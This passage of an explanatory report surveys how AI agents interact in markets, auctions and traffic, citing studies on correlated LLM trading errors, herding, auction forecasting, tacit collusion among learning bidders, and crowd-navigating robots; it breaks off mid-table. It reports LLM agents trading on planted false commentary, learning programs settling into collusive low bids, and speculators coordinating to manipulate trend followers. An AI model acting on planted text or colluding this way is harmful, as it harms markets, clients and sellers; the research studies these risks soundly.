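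Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the "errors" need not be mistakes. If analysts are gloomy and two models both sell more than the price gap alone would justify, their errors are correlated even if selling is sensible. So the result may partly show that better models notice the same relevant facts. Averaging five answers also removes randomness that a single live order would contain, which probably makes the models look more alike than they would in a market.

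The statistical evidence is weaker than 21 pairs might suggest, because each model appears in six of them. The researchers checked their formula on groups of two to eight agents, drawn from the seven models with repeats allowed, so the figure for 100 agents is an extrapolation.

### Better prices, until everyone reads the same false story

Correlated behavior can be useful if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each copy received a noisy estimate of the true value, recent prices, and a record of its own cash and shares.

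The price followed the true value more closely as language models made up more of the market. When they were the only traders, the remaining error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more strongly when they saw a gap between the price and the true value left smaller errors. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was the most cautious, so it left the largest error. However, random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the agents didn't have to discover the true value from one another's offers, as traders in Vernon Smith's auction do.

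Every agent then received eight pieces of market commentary per round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the mixed comments, all three models' orders did so every time.

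An agent that followed the false commentary would value a $120 share at between $84 and $96, depending on how it interpreted the percentage. If every agent did this, the market would undervalue the share by at least $24. The experiment shows that these models often accept a consistent false story, even when it contradicts an estimate they can see. It doesn't show that they would independently draw the same wrong conclusion from ordinary news.

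The evidence has other limits. Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times in the first market experiment and three times in the second, and most of the models were small or inexpensive. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the results don't show how a mixture would have behaved. Mixing models might not help much here, since every agent would still read the same commentary.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) estimate how many agents must react alike to cause a crash. They first showed three language models a fake headline about an accounting investigation, and the models usually sold everything. They then simulated agents that made the same choices as the models, each managing 300 shares of a stock that seems to have been thinly traded. With agents based on a DeepSeek model, the headline drove the price down by at least 5% in 2% of runs with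 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300.

The 200 agents held 60,000 shares in total. In the same market, a program could sell twice as many over ten minutes and lower the price by only 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall because all their orders arrived within four minutes, faster than bargain hunters could buy the shares. A busier market would need more agents to produce the same crash.

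### Language models herd less than people

Economists often use "herding" in a narrower sense, to mean ignoring one's own information and copying other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models for this at the US Federal Reserve by repeating a 2009 experiment that had tested 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, a share was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and had a private hint about the value that was right 70% of the time. In every round, all the traders said what they would do after a good hint and after a bad one. The experimenters then picked one of them at random to trade, and a market maker adjusted the price.

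In the first version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so a trader always did best by following the hint. In the second, the market maker didn't know whether the traders had any useful information and therefore adjusted the price too slowly. Copying others could then be profitable. These are the percentages of decisions, averaged over four language models:

| | Copying never pays: people | Copying never pays: models | Copying can pay: people | Copying can pay: models |
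|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint, good or bad | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Copied the majority regardless of the hint | 4.9 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Traded against the majority regardless of the hint | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The remaining decisions were mostly choices not to trade after one or both hints. Hansen and Lee estimated the human figures in the last two rows because the original study didn't break them down this way.

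The models avoided herding because they mostly ignored what other traders had done, which was a poor reason. In one session of the second version, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad hint, calculated from that hint alone that the share was worth 30, and chose to sell. But the buyers had probably received good hints. Each purchase multiplied the odds of a valuable share by about 2.3, and the one sale cancelled one purchase, so the odds had risen from even to about 11.5 to 1. Claude's bad hint reduced them only to about 5 to 1, which made the share worth 83, so Claude should have bought at 62.

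In the second version, copying was the most profitable choice in over a third of the models' decisions, but they never copied. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was profitable, the models copied the majority in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings nearly quadrupled. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore bring herding back. In longer simulations with these more profitable agents, prices usually reached the true value faster, but a few misleading early trades occasionally left the market stuck at the wrong price.

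These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because each trader in the Federal Reserve experiment had a separate hint. When agents have different information, ignoring the crowd keeps them from all making the same error. If they all read the same false report, they can still sell together while ignoring one another.

A variation of the experiment shows how traders can make the same error without copying each other. Hansen and Lee replaced the neutral colours of the hints with red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as it had with neutral colours. All four models tested, including Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, are now old. Only one trader acted per round, so the experiment couldn't produce a rush of simultaneous orders.

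Earlier market experiments also give reasons for caution. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, the agents' final portfolios were more alike than people's. Ouyang and Sui found that their agents acted very consistently on their forecasts. If many such agents share a mistaken forecast, most of them will probably trade on it.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Agents might also profit from traders who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covers research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these positive-feedback investors.

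Suppose that several speculators know a share is worth $100. If they buy together and push the price to $105, trend followers may then push it to $110, where the speculators can sell at a profit. Each speculator would like to sell just before the others do, so the scheme works only if they all wait until the trend followers start buying. An agent that considers only its next trade has no reason to start such a scheme, because the profit comes from how other investors respond later.

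An earlier version of Hansen and Lee (2025) describes simulations by Dou and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning agents coordinated their trades and earned more than they normally would under competition. These agents gain by acting together, so the problem differs from correlated errors. More accurate agents would make fewer shared mistakes but would still have an incentive to coordinate.

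### Which remedies reduce the risk?

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) found that spreading agents across more AI companies to make them less similar did nothing to reduce market-wide crashes in a simulation of AI-managed savings.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how closely the agents' views agree. One of these measurements is the floor that Ross and colleagues estimated, so the study isn't independent evidence for it. The agents trade 20 large US shares, with returns drawn from 1990–2022 records. Each agent favours some shares over others and runs a risk check every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% have a rule that halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

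In September 2026, one company accounted for about 80% of chatbot use. Kohli calculates that at this level of concentration, the agents' views are only as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Dividing the clients evenly among a huge number of companies would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to only 3.5, because models from different companies often agree.

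Yet concentration didn't make market-wide crashes worse. An agent usually sells one share to buy another, so similar views mainly cause crowding in particular shares. The whole market falls when risk checks make many agents cut their holdings at once. Something like this happened without AI in October 1987, when investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell.

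Kohli measures crash risk by how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The threshold for those cases was a fall of about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These are the effects of several remedies on that measure at the 5% level, with 95% margins of error:

| Remedy | Change in crash risk (%) |
|---|---|
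| Ten AI companies of equal size | 0 ± 5 |
| Much more personalized views | +6 ± 3 |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | +12 ± 4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24 ± 6 |
| Limiting the agents' trading when their combined orders surge | −35 ± 4 |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52 ± 6 |
| The last three together | −63 ± 4 |

Randomness helps in the El Farol bar problem because it makes people choose differently. Here, adding randomness to agents' views made them trade far more, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. It also didn't stop the risk checks from making agents sell at the same time. Giving agents different risk settings worked much better because it spread out the selling.

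The best remedy also depended on the type of risk check. In a simulation where every agent sold in response to volatility, giving agents different settings cut crash risk by 65%, while slowing their trading cut it by 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, slower trading cut crash risk by 34%. Different settings had no clear effect in that case because clients had already accumulated different losses and so reached their selling points at different times.

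The limit on trading resembles a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses a market after a large fall. The simulation already included a version of the US circuit breaker that takes effect when the market has fallen 7% in a day. Kohli argues that such breakers remain necessary but act late. The new limit responds to the agents' combined orders, so it can take effect before prices have fallen that far. The limit was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when Kohli combined it with slower trading and different risk settings. The combination had no measurable cost to clients.

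Having more AI companies reduced the market's fall when one company's model was at fault, but not when the same false view reached every company's agents. Kohli gave the agents of a single company a false pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by about 1.1% if the company served 80% of clients, but by only 0.2% if it was one of ten equal companies. When every agent received the false view, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

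Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the three remedies combined, this fell to about 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6. In the slower crisis of 2008, the agents made the market's low slightly less severe because they had sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

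The ranking of the remedies is probably more informative than the exact percentages. The combination cut crash risk by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions. But the model leaves out professional traders, who might either buy when the agents push prices too low or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. The result for AI companies also depends on the assumption that agents' ordinary views are mainly about which shares to prefer. If language models often became pessimistic about the whole market at the same time, similar views would matter more.

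### Warnings and tests at the Bank of England

Central banks are studying these risks before there is much agentic trading to observe. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Breeden rejected the charge and said the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, which would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse.

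In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden described no market fall caused by AI agents, but warned that firms' use of them could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents drifted from the goals their owners gave them.

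The Bank has run stress exercises over several rounds, so that participants can respond as they learn what others have done. It is now experimenting with simulations of AI agents, together with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They want to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore remedies, such as building public policy goals into agents' objectives, or a market-wide mechanism to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. The speech gave no test results for these remedies.

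Breeden also said that the existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that it would be unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action they take. Reporting on the speech for Reuters, Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. US regulators replaced their main guidance on financial model risk in April 2026. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and excludes both.

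## What goes wrong in auctions?

The traders in the last two sections mostly bought and sold a single kind of asset. Auctions often sell several things at once, and a bidder may want them only together. For example, a traveller who can't get a flight has no use for a hotel room.

### The exposure problem

Suppose an agent wants two items that are worth 100 together and nothing apart. Each item has its own second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In each auction, the top rival bid is equally likely to be 20 or 70, whatever happens in the other. If the agent wins only one item, it pays at least 20 for something useless. Auction theorists call this risk the exposure problem.

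If the auctions run in sequence, the agent can work backwards. Once it owns the first item, the second is worth the full 100, so it should bid 100, and it will pay 45 on average. That makes the first item worth 55, so the agent should bid 55 for it. Half the time it wins the first auction, pays 20, and ends up 35 ahead on average after buying the second item. The other half, it skips the second auction and pays nothing, so the plan earns 17.5 on average.

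If both auctions close at the same moment, the agent can't wait to see whether it has won the first. These are its profits from two plans:

| Top rival bids | Chance | Bid 55 on both | Bid above 70 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 1/4 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 and 70, in either order | 1/2 | −20 | 10 |
| 70 and 70 | 1/4 | 0 | −40 |
| Average | | 5 | 10 |

The best simultaneous plan is to bid above 70 on both items. The agent sometimes overpays for the pair, but it never wins only one item. An agent that knew both rival bids in advance would earn 20 on average. Bidding in sequence earns seven-eighths of that, and bidding simultaneously earns half.

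Letting bidders watch the prices rise doesn't remove the problem. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three items. One agent needs all three, which are worth 15 to it as a set, while two rivals want only one item each. If everyone keeps bidding on whatever looks best at current prices, the rivals may take two of the items, leaving the agent to pay 5 for the third, which is no use to it alone. Bidders see the standing bids after every round, so these auctions aren't simultaneous-move games as a whole. But the agent still risks buying only part of the set, because no sale is final until all the auctions end.

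A combinatorial auction, which accepts bids on whole packages, avoids the problem. But it needs one organizer with authority over everything for sale, and related markets often have different owners.

### When two agents trust the same forecast

The agent in the example knew the odds of each rival bid. In practice it would have to forecast them, and other bidders would be forecasting too.

Suppose a second agent with the same needs enters, and both believe that the top rival bid will be 20 or 70. Both bid 75 on each item, and ties go to a random bidder, so each item sells for 75. Half the time, one agent wins the pair and pays 150 for something worth 100. The rest of the time, each agent pays 75 for one item, which is useless alone. Each agent loses 50 on average, although it expected to gain 10. If both then forecast prices of 75, neither bids, and prices drop back to 20 or 70. Each forecast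 fails because both agents act on it, as happens with a shared attendance forecast at El Farol.

### Forecasting hotel prices

The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, tested such forecasts in tournaments. Eight software travel agents each arranged trips for eight clients, buying flights, hotel rooms and event tickets. Flight prices tended to rise, so agents had reason to buy flights before they knew what the hotels would cost. Each hotel had 16 rooms a night, which went to the 16 highest bids at the price of the 16th. The hotel auctions ran side by side but closed one at a time in random order, so they were only partly simultaneous. Agents saw regular price quotes but learned little from the early ones, because few agents bid seriously until the first closing was near.

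*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) compared the opening forecasts of 13 agents over 60 games from the 2002 semifinals and finals. Most agents used averages of past prices, but one, Walverine, used none. It calculated the prices at which expected demand for each night's rooms would equal 16 if every agent chose the best trips at those prices. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the best machine-learning forecasts and significantly more accurate than the rest.

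The three most accurate agents were the only ones that took flight prices into account. A cheap flight on a given day attracts more travellers, who then compete for rooms. Because of its forecast errors, Walverine chose trips worth 38 points less per client than those it could have chosen with perfect forecasts. The loss rose to 48 points when it ignored flight prices.

Accurate forecasts didn't guarantee a win. Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists, and the winner, WhiteBear, had based its opening forecasts on past averages. But in controlled games among versions of Walverine, Wellman and colleagues found that each point of forecasting loss per client lowered an agent's total score by 9 to 12 points, more than the roughly eight points one would expect with eight clients.

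RoxyBot, which narrowly won the 2006 competition, also forecast hotel prices by simulating the whole market (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014, *RoxyBot-06*). In each simulated auction, the price of a room rose until demand no longer exceeded supply. RoxyBot ran many simulations to get a range of possible prices, chose the bids that did best on average across them, and repeated the process as real prices came in. It didn't model how rivals might change their strategies in response to its own.

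### Forecasts that come true when everyone uses them

Walverine assumed that every agent would act on the prices it predicted. Osepayshvili and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let s be a rule that converts a price forecast F, which gives the probability of each price, into bids. The forecast is self-confirming if

F = the distribution of prices that results when every bidder uses s with forecast F.

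They find such forecasts by simulation. Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012), in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, use this version of the procedure:

1. Start with a rough forecast F, such as one that makes all prices equally likely.
2. Simulate a large number of auctions, up to a million, drawing new private values for the bidders each time. Everyone bids using F. Record the resulting distribution of prices, F′.
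3. Compare the probabilities that F and F′ give to a price of x or less, for every x. If the largest gap is below a threshold, such as one percentage point, stop.
4. Otherwise, replace F with a weighted average of F and F′, and return to step 2.

The procedure can fail because a self-confirming forecast may not exist. Suppose one bidder values a pair of items at 30 and either item alone at nothing, while another wants just one item and values it at 20. If the two prices add up to less than 30, the first bidder wants both items and the second wants the cheaper one, so they clash. If the prices add up to more than 30, the first bidder wants nothing, and at least one item goes unsold despite its positive price. When Osepayshvili and colleagues tested their procedure on this case, the forecast cycled without settling, and bidders that relied on it generally lost money.

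Self-confirming forecasts worked much better when bidders' values varied. In a simulated market, five bidders competed for five time slots on a shared resource, each needing between one and five slots to finish a job. The procedure for finding a self-confirming forecast settled after six iterations, with average prices falling from 10.8 for the earliest slot to 1.0 for the last. It also settled within 11 iterations in 21 other versions of the market. With five bidders and five slots, if everyone else used the self-confirming forecast, no bidder could gain by switching to any of 52 other strategies. In 15 of 16 further settings, the best switch the researchers found gained less than 2%, and in the other it gained 5%.

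Those auctions had visible rounds, but Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald studied simultaneous auctions, where sealed bids on every item are due at the same time. They prove that if bidders' values are independent and each bids optimally given a self-confirming forecast, the result is a Nash equilibrium. An agent therefore needs only the probability distribution of the highest rival bids, not a separate model of each rival.

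An agent also has to find the best bids. The best method tested, LocalBid, starts with a rough set of bids and improves them one at a time. It sets each bid to the amount that the item would add on average, given the agent's chances of winning the others. In one market, this earned 98.8% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 66.1% for a simpler rule. But LocalBid can get stuck on bids that aren't the best. In the two-item example above, an agent that starts with bids of 55 on both items has a 50% chance of winning each one, so each adds 50 on average. LocalBid would lower both bids to 50 and stop, earning 5. If it started above 70, it would raise both bids to 100 and earn 10.

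Wellman and colleagues compared 44 strategies in five simulated markets, some with items useful mainly in combination and others with interchangeable items. Versions of LocalBid with self-confirming forecasts were part of the equilibrium in four markets and came close in the fifth. These results show that the approach is hard to beat among bidders who also play well and whose values come from a known distribution. An agent facing rivals who bid on some other basis would still have to learn how those rivals bid.

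### Advertising rivals that react

In online advertising, an ad exchange may auction the space on a web page among many bidding programs in the milliseconds before the page loads. Bids are sealed, so the programs in each auction effectively move at the same time, but the same programs compete thousands of times a day and can react to earlier results.

Developers often train bidding programs on records of past auctions. *AuctionNet* (2024), a benchmark derived from a real advertising platform, provides a dataset and a simulated environment in which bidding agents compete. Training on the dataset alone has the same drawback as a backtest, because the recorded rivals don't react to a new agent.

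Many rivals react by design, because they have budgets to spend. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, simulates programs that pace their spending with a number μ. In one version,

bid = value ÷ (1 + μ),

and after each of T auctions the program multiplies μ by

exp[(payment − budget per auction) ÷ √T].

Suppose μ is 1, so the program bids half of what each ad is worth to it. It has a budget of 0.5 per auction for 1,000 auctions. If a new agent learns from old records that the program bids half, and outbids it 50 times in a row, the program spends nothing in those auctions and μ falls to about 0.45. The program now bids 69% of each ad's value, so the new agent's records are out of date.

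### Programs that learn to bid low

When all the bidders keep learning, they may end up bidding far below what an item is worth to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learning programs bid against each other in up to a million auctions. Both programs valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In second-price auctions, they settled on the competitive bid of 0.95, which was also the seller's average revenue. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, average revenue was 0.24.

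The programs didn't communicate, and their only record of past rounds was their estimates of what each bid was worth. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to what happens when the programs bid different amounts. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one tries 0.25, it wins every time and earns 0.75. The other starts losing, experiments, and may also settle on 0.25. Each now earns 0.375, less than their estimates for bidding 0.20, so they tend to drift back down. A winner that has bid too high also learns to cut its bid to just above its rival's. This wouldn't help in a second-price auction, where the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

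More information can break the cycle. If the exchange reveals the lowest bid that would have won, a program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned. After its rival moves to 0.25, it can calculate that a bid of 0.20 would now earn nothing, so it stops relying on its old estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that with this feedback, bids in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions from second-price to first-price.

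*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) reproduced the low bids but found that they depended on the programs' settings. The original programs began with very high estimates for every bid, which made them experiment heavily at first. Programs that began with estimates of zero and kept experimenting at a steady rate reached the competitive level. Bids also rose when programs gave less weight to future rewards, and when a Q-learner was paired with Exp3, a different learning method. Most other pairings of different methods also reached equilibrium. Low bids therefore seem much less likely when rival firms use different software than when they use copies of the same program.

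Bichler and colleagues offer another explanation for why some exchanges lost revenue after switching to first-price auctions. Advertisers often want the highest return per dollar rather than the highest total profit. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the minimum bid is 0.05. In equilibrium, a profit-seeking bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 in a first-price auction, while one seeking the highest return per dollar bids only 0.25, so low bids alone are poor evidence of collusion.

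Rawat's simulations, revised in 2026, suggest that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are always better for sellers. When the bidders were Q-learners with fixed values, the format made little difference on average across many settings. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with contextual bandits, which learn how the value of each bid depends on the circumstances. First-price auctions raised more with budget-pacing programs, which Rawat says dominate major ad platforms. Adding bidders or loosening budgets usually mattered more than how the programs learned.

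Some kinds of learner can't settle into collusion, at least in a related game where two sellers repeatedly set prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, consider learners that almost never choose an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. They prove that two such learners will almost always set prices within two price steps of the competitive level. Q-learning isn't in this group because it also counts future rewards, so it may pass up a price cut that would raise its profit now but lead to lower prices later. This fits the finding that Q-learners bid higher when they give future rewards less weight.

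The concern extends beyond advertising to electricity markets. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that simulated bidders learned to keep profits above the competitive level, particularly when the network was congested. The paper presents this as a warning, not a conclusive result.

### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid in an auction without being trained on it, but how they bid may depend on how the auction is described. In the experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), three language-model bidders with private values between $0 and $49 compete in two formats. One is a sealed second-price auction. In the other, the price rises in 50-cent steps, and bidders choose at each step whether to stay without being told when a rival leaves.

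The second format is effectively simultaneous too, although it looks like a series of turns. As the price rises, a bidder learns only that the auction isn't over, so its plan is just a price at which to leave. The best plan is also the same in both formats, apart from rounding. A bidder does best by bidding the item's full value in the first and staying until the price reaches that value in the second. If a model bids differently in the two, it must be reacting to how the auction is presented.

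*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, May 2026) is a benchmark that embeds auctions in a longer game based on a German card game. Four players collect sets of four matching animals, and a player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets. An auction is a sequence of rounds in which all the bidders name a price or pass at the same time. After each round they see the highest bid and can raise it in the next, until everyone passes. The auctioneer can then sell the animal to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid.

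Players can also challenge each other for animals by making a hidden offer of money cards, some of which are worth nothing. The other player must accept or make a counter-offer without seeing the amount, so the two players effectively move at the same time.

Seven low-cost language models and three simple programs played 242 games. The best program, TrackerAgent, counts cards, estimates how much money each rival has, and bids just above that. It ranked above every model except Gemini 3 Flash, and the margins of error for those two overlapped. SetRaceAgent, which bids hard for animals that bring it closer to a complete set, ranked above five of the seven models.

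Games with one model against three programs show the differences more clearly. If all four players were equally good, the model would win 25% of these games. Over 28 games each, Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50.0%. GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won between 7% and 14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only four games and won one.

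Some models bid money they didn't have, though none did so in more than 1.2% of auctions. The programs never did. Wasteful spending probably mattered more. Gemini 3 Flash typically earned 1.77 points for each coin it spent, TrackerAgent earned 1.55, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite earned 0.23.

Agents also raised their own bids when these were already the highest. A leading bidder normally loses nothing by passing, because it can respond in the next round if a rival bids more. DeepSeek once went from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. This habit doesn't explain who won, since TrackerAgent raised its own leading bids in 58.7% of cases, while the weak Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 9.1%.

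The programs had the advantage of receiving exact data, while the models had to keep track of the game from text descriptions. Müller and Müller also limited the models to low reasoning effort and didn't remind them to check their money before bidding. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would play. A simple remedy for the weaker models would be to have ordinary software count the cards and money and reject any bid the agent can't pay.

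## What goes wrong in traffic?

A car or robot that stops because it can't predict the people around it is still in their way, whereas a bidder that can't predict its rivals can usually sit out an auction and lose little.

### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a busy room forecasts where each person will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area each person might reach. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover the whole room, so every path looks unsafe and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

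*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can get stuck in a crowd however precisely it forecasts each person's path. Suppose three people walk shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards the robot, and it knows exactly where each would go if it weren't there. That forecast contains no gap, so the robot finds no way through, although somebody would step aside. In one trial, a robot ran into a wall while trying to make way for people in a cafeteria.

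The repair is to forecast everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate forecast for each path and multiply these together. They then multiply the result by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, 2h² = 1 and distances in metres, the factor is 0.95 at three metres, 0.63 at one metre and 0.10 at ten centimetres. Sets of paths that nearly collide become very unlikely, and those in which somebody makes room become more likely. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the next step of its own path in that set, and repeats the calculation with fresh observations.

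The researchers tested this at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where the robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. Over 488 completed runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best joint planner. At a density of nearly one person per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably influenced the crowd, but this applied to all the planners. People had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. They largely overlooked the original version, so the researchers gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

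### One merge, two forecasts

Suppose two cars approach a merge and exactly one of them will yield, with each equally likely to be the one. A forecaster that treats the cars separately gives each a 50% chance of going, which is correct. But it then multiplies these chances to get the probability of each combination:

| | Separate forecasts (%) | Joint forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 25 | 50 |
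| B goes, A yields | 25 | 50 |
| Both go | 25 | 0 |
| Both yield | 25 | 0 |

Both forecasters are right about each car, so scoring cars one at a time can't show any difference between the forecasters. A third car that relies on the separate forecasts would predict a crash at one merge in four. Over ten such merges, it would put the chance of seeing at least one crash at 94%, so it might never set out.

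Joint forecasts can mislead too. In recorded traffic, driver B may yield whenever driver A goes, partly because A waits for B to slow down first. A planner that concludes "B will yield if I go" may pull out in front of a driver who has already decided not to stop. *HiCrowd* (2026) found a similar weakness in robots. Planners trained by reinforcement learning had more collisions when pedestrians followed recorded paths and didn't react to the robot. With the paper's own method, the robot follows groups of people moving in the same direction, and it froze least often in every setting.

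Some benchmarks do score joint forecasts. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a challenge on pairs of interacting road users. A model can predict up to six joint futures covering eight seconds, and a future counts as correct only if it places both road users close to where they actually went. Six predictions can cover all four combinations when two cars have two options each, but not all eight when three cars do.

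In Waymo's Sim Agents challenge, a model is given 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must then simulate the whole scene, with up to 128 road users, for eight seconds. The score reflects how probable the real movements were under the model, based on features such as speeds, distances and collisions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) lists scores under the 2023 rules. The best model listed scored 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the recording itself. A model in which nobody moves scored 0.50, so a score of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds. A model in which everybody keeps going straight scored 0.32, largely because it caused so many collisions.

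### Copying a recording and driving a car

Many driving planners learn by imitating recorded human driving. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark built from such recordings, tests them in three ways. In the open-loop test, the planner only proposes a path, and the score depends on how closely it matches the human driver's. In the two closed-loop tests, the planner steers the simulated car. In one, the other cars follow the recording even if they hit the planner's car. In the other, they react using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

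Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios. All scores are out of 100:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others follow recording | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's own drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Open (learned; can't see other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
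| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (a rule from 2000) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

A perfect copy of the human's drive scored only 80 once the other cars could react, presumably because those cars no longer moved as they had when the human was driving. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although its only inputs were its route and its own recent movement. A high open-loop score is therefore not evidence that a planner can forecast other road users.

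PDM-Open's main problem, however, was that its own small errors accumulated until it left the road, much as errors build up when a world model works from its own predictions. The reactions of other cars don't explain most of the gap. PDM-Open did about as badly when those cars followed the recording as when they reacted.

PDM-Closed did well with very crude forecasts. It assumes that everyone else will keep the same speed and direction, simulates 15 short plans and picks the best. It had some advantages in this test, because its method of choosing plans closely resembles the benchmark's scoring and it builds on IDM, the model that controls the other cars. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that using IDM for the other cars may unfairly favour IDM planners over learned ones.

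### Apple's self-taught drivers

By 2025, learned planners had caught up in the reactive test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained the planner with the best result entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, using no human driving data.

One neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time. Each earns rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and loses points for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights or stop signs. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. Drivers can't see one another's weights or destinations. To stop the network from relying on others to cooperate, the simulation also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

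Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, it would have cost less than $8,000. They then tested the network without further training:

| Test | Apple's policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
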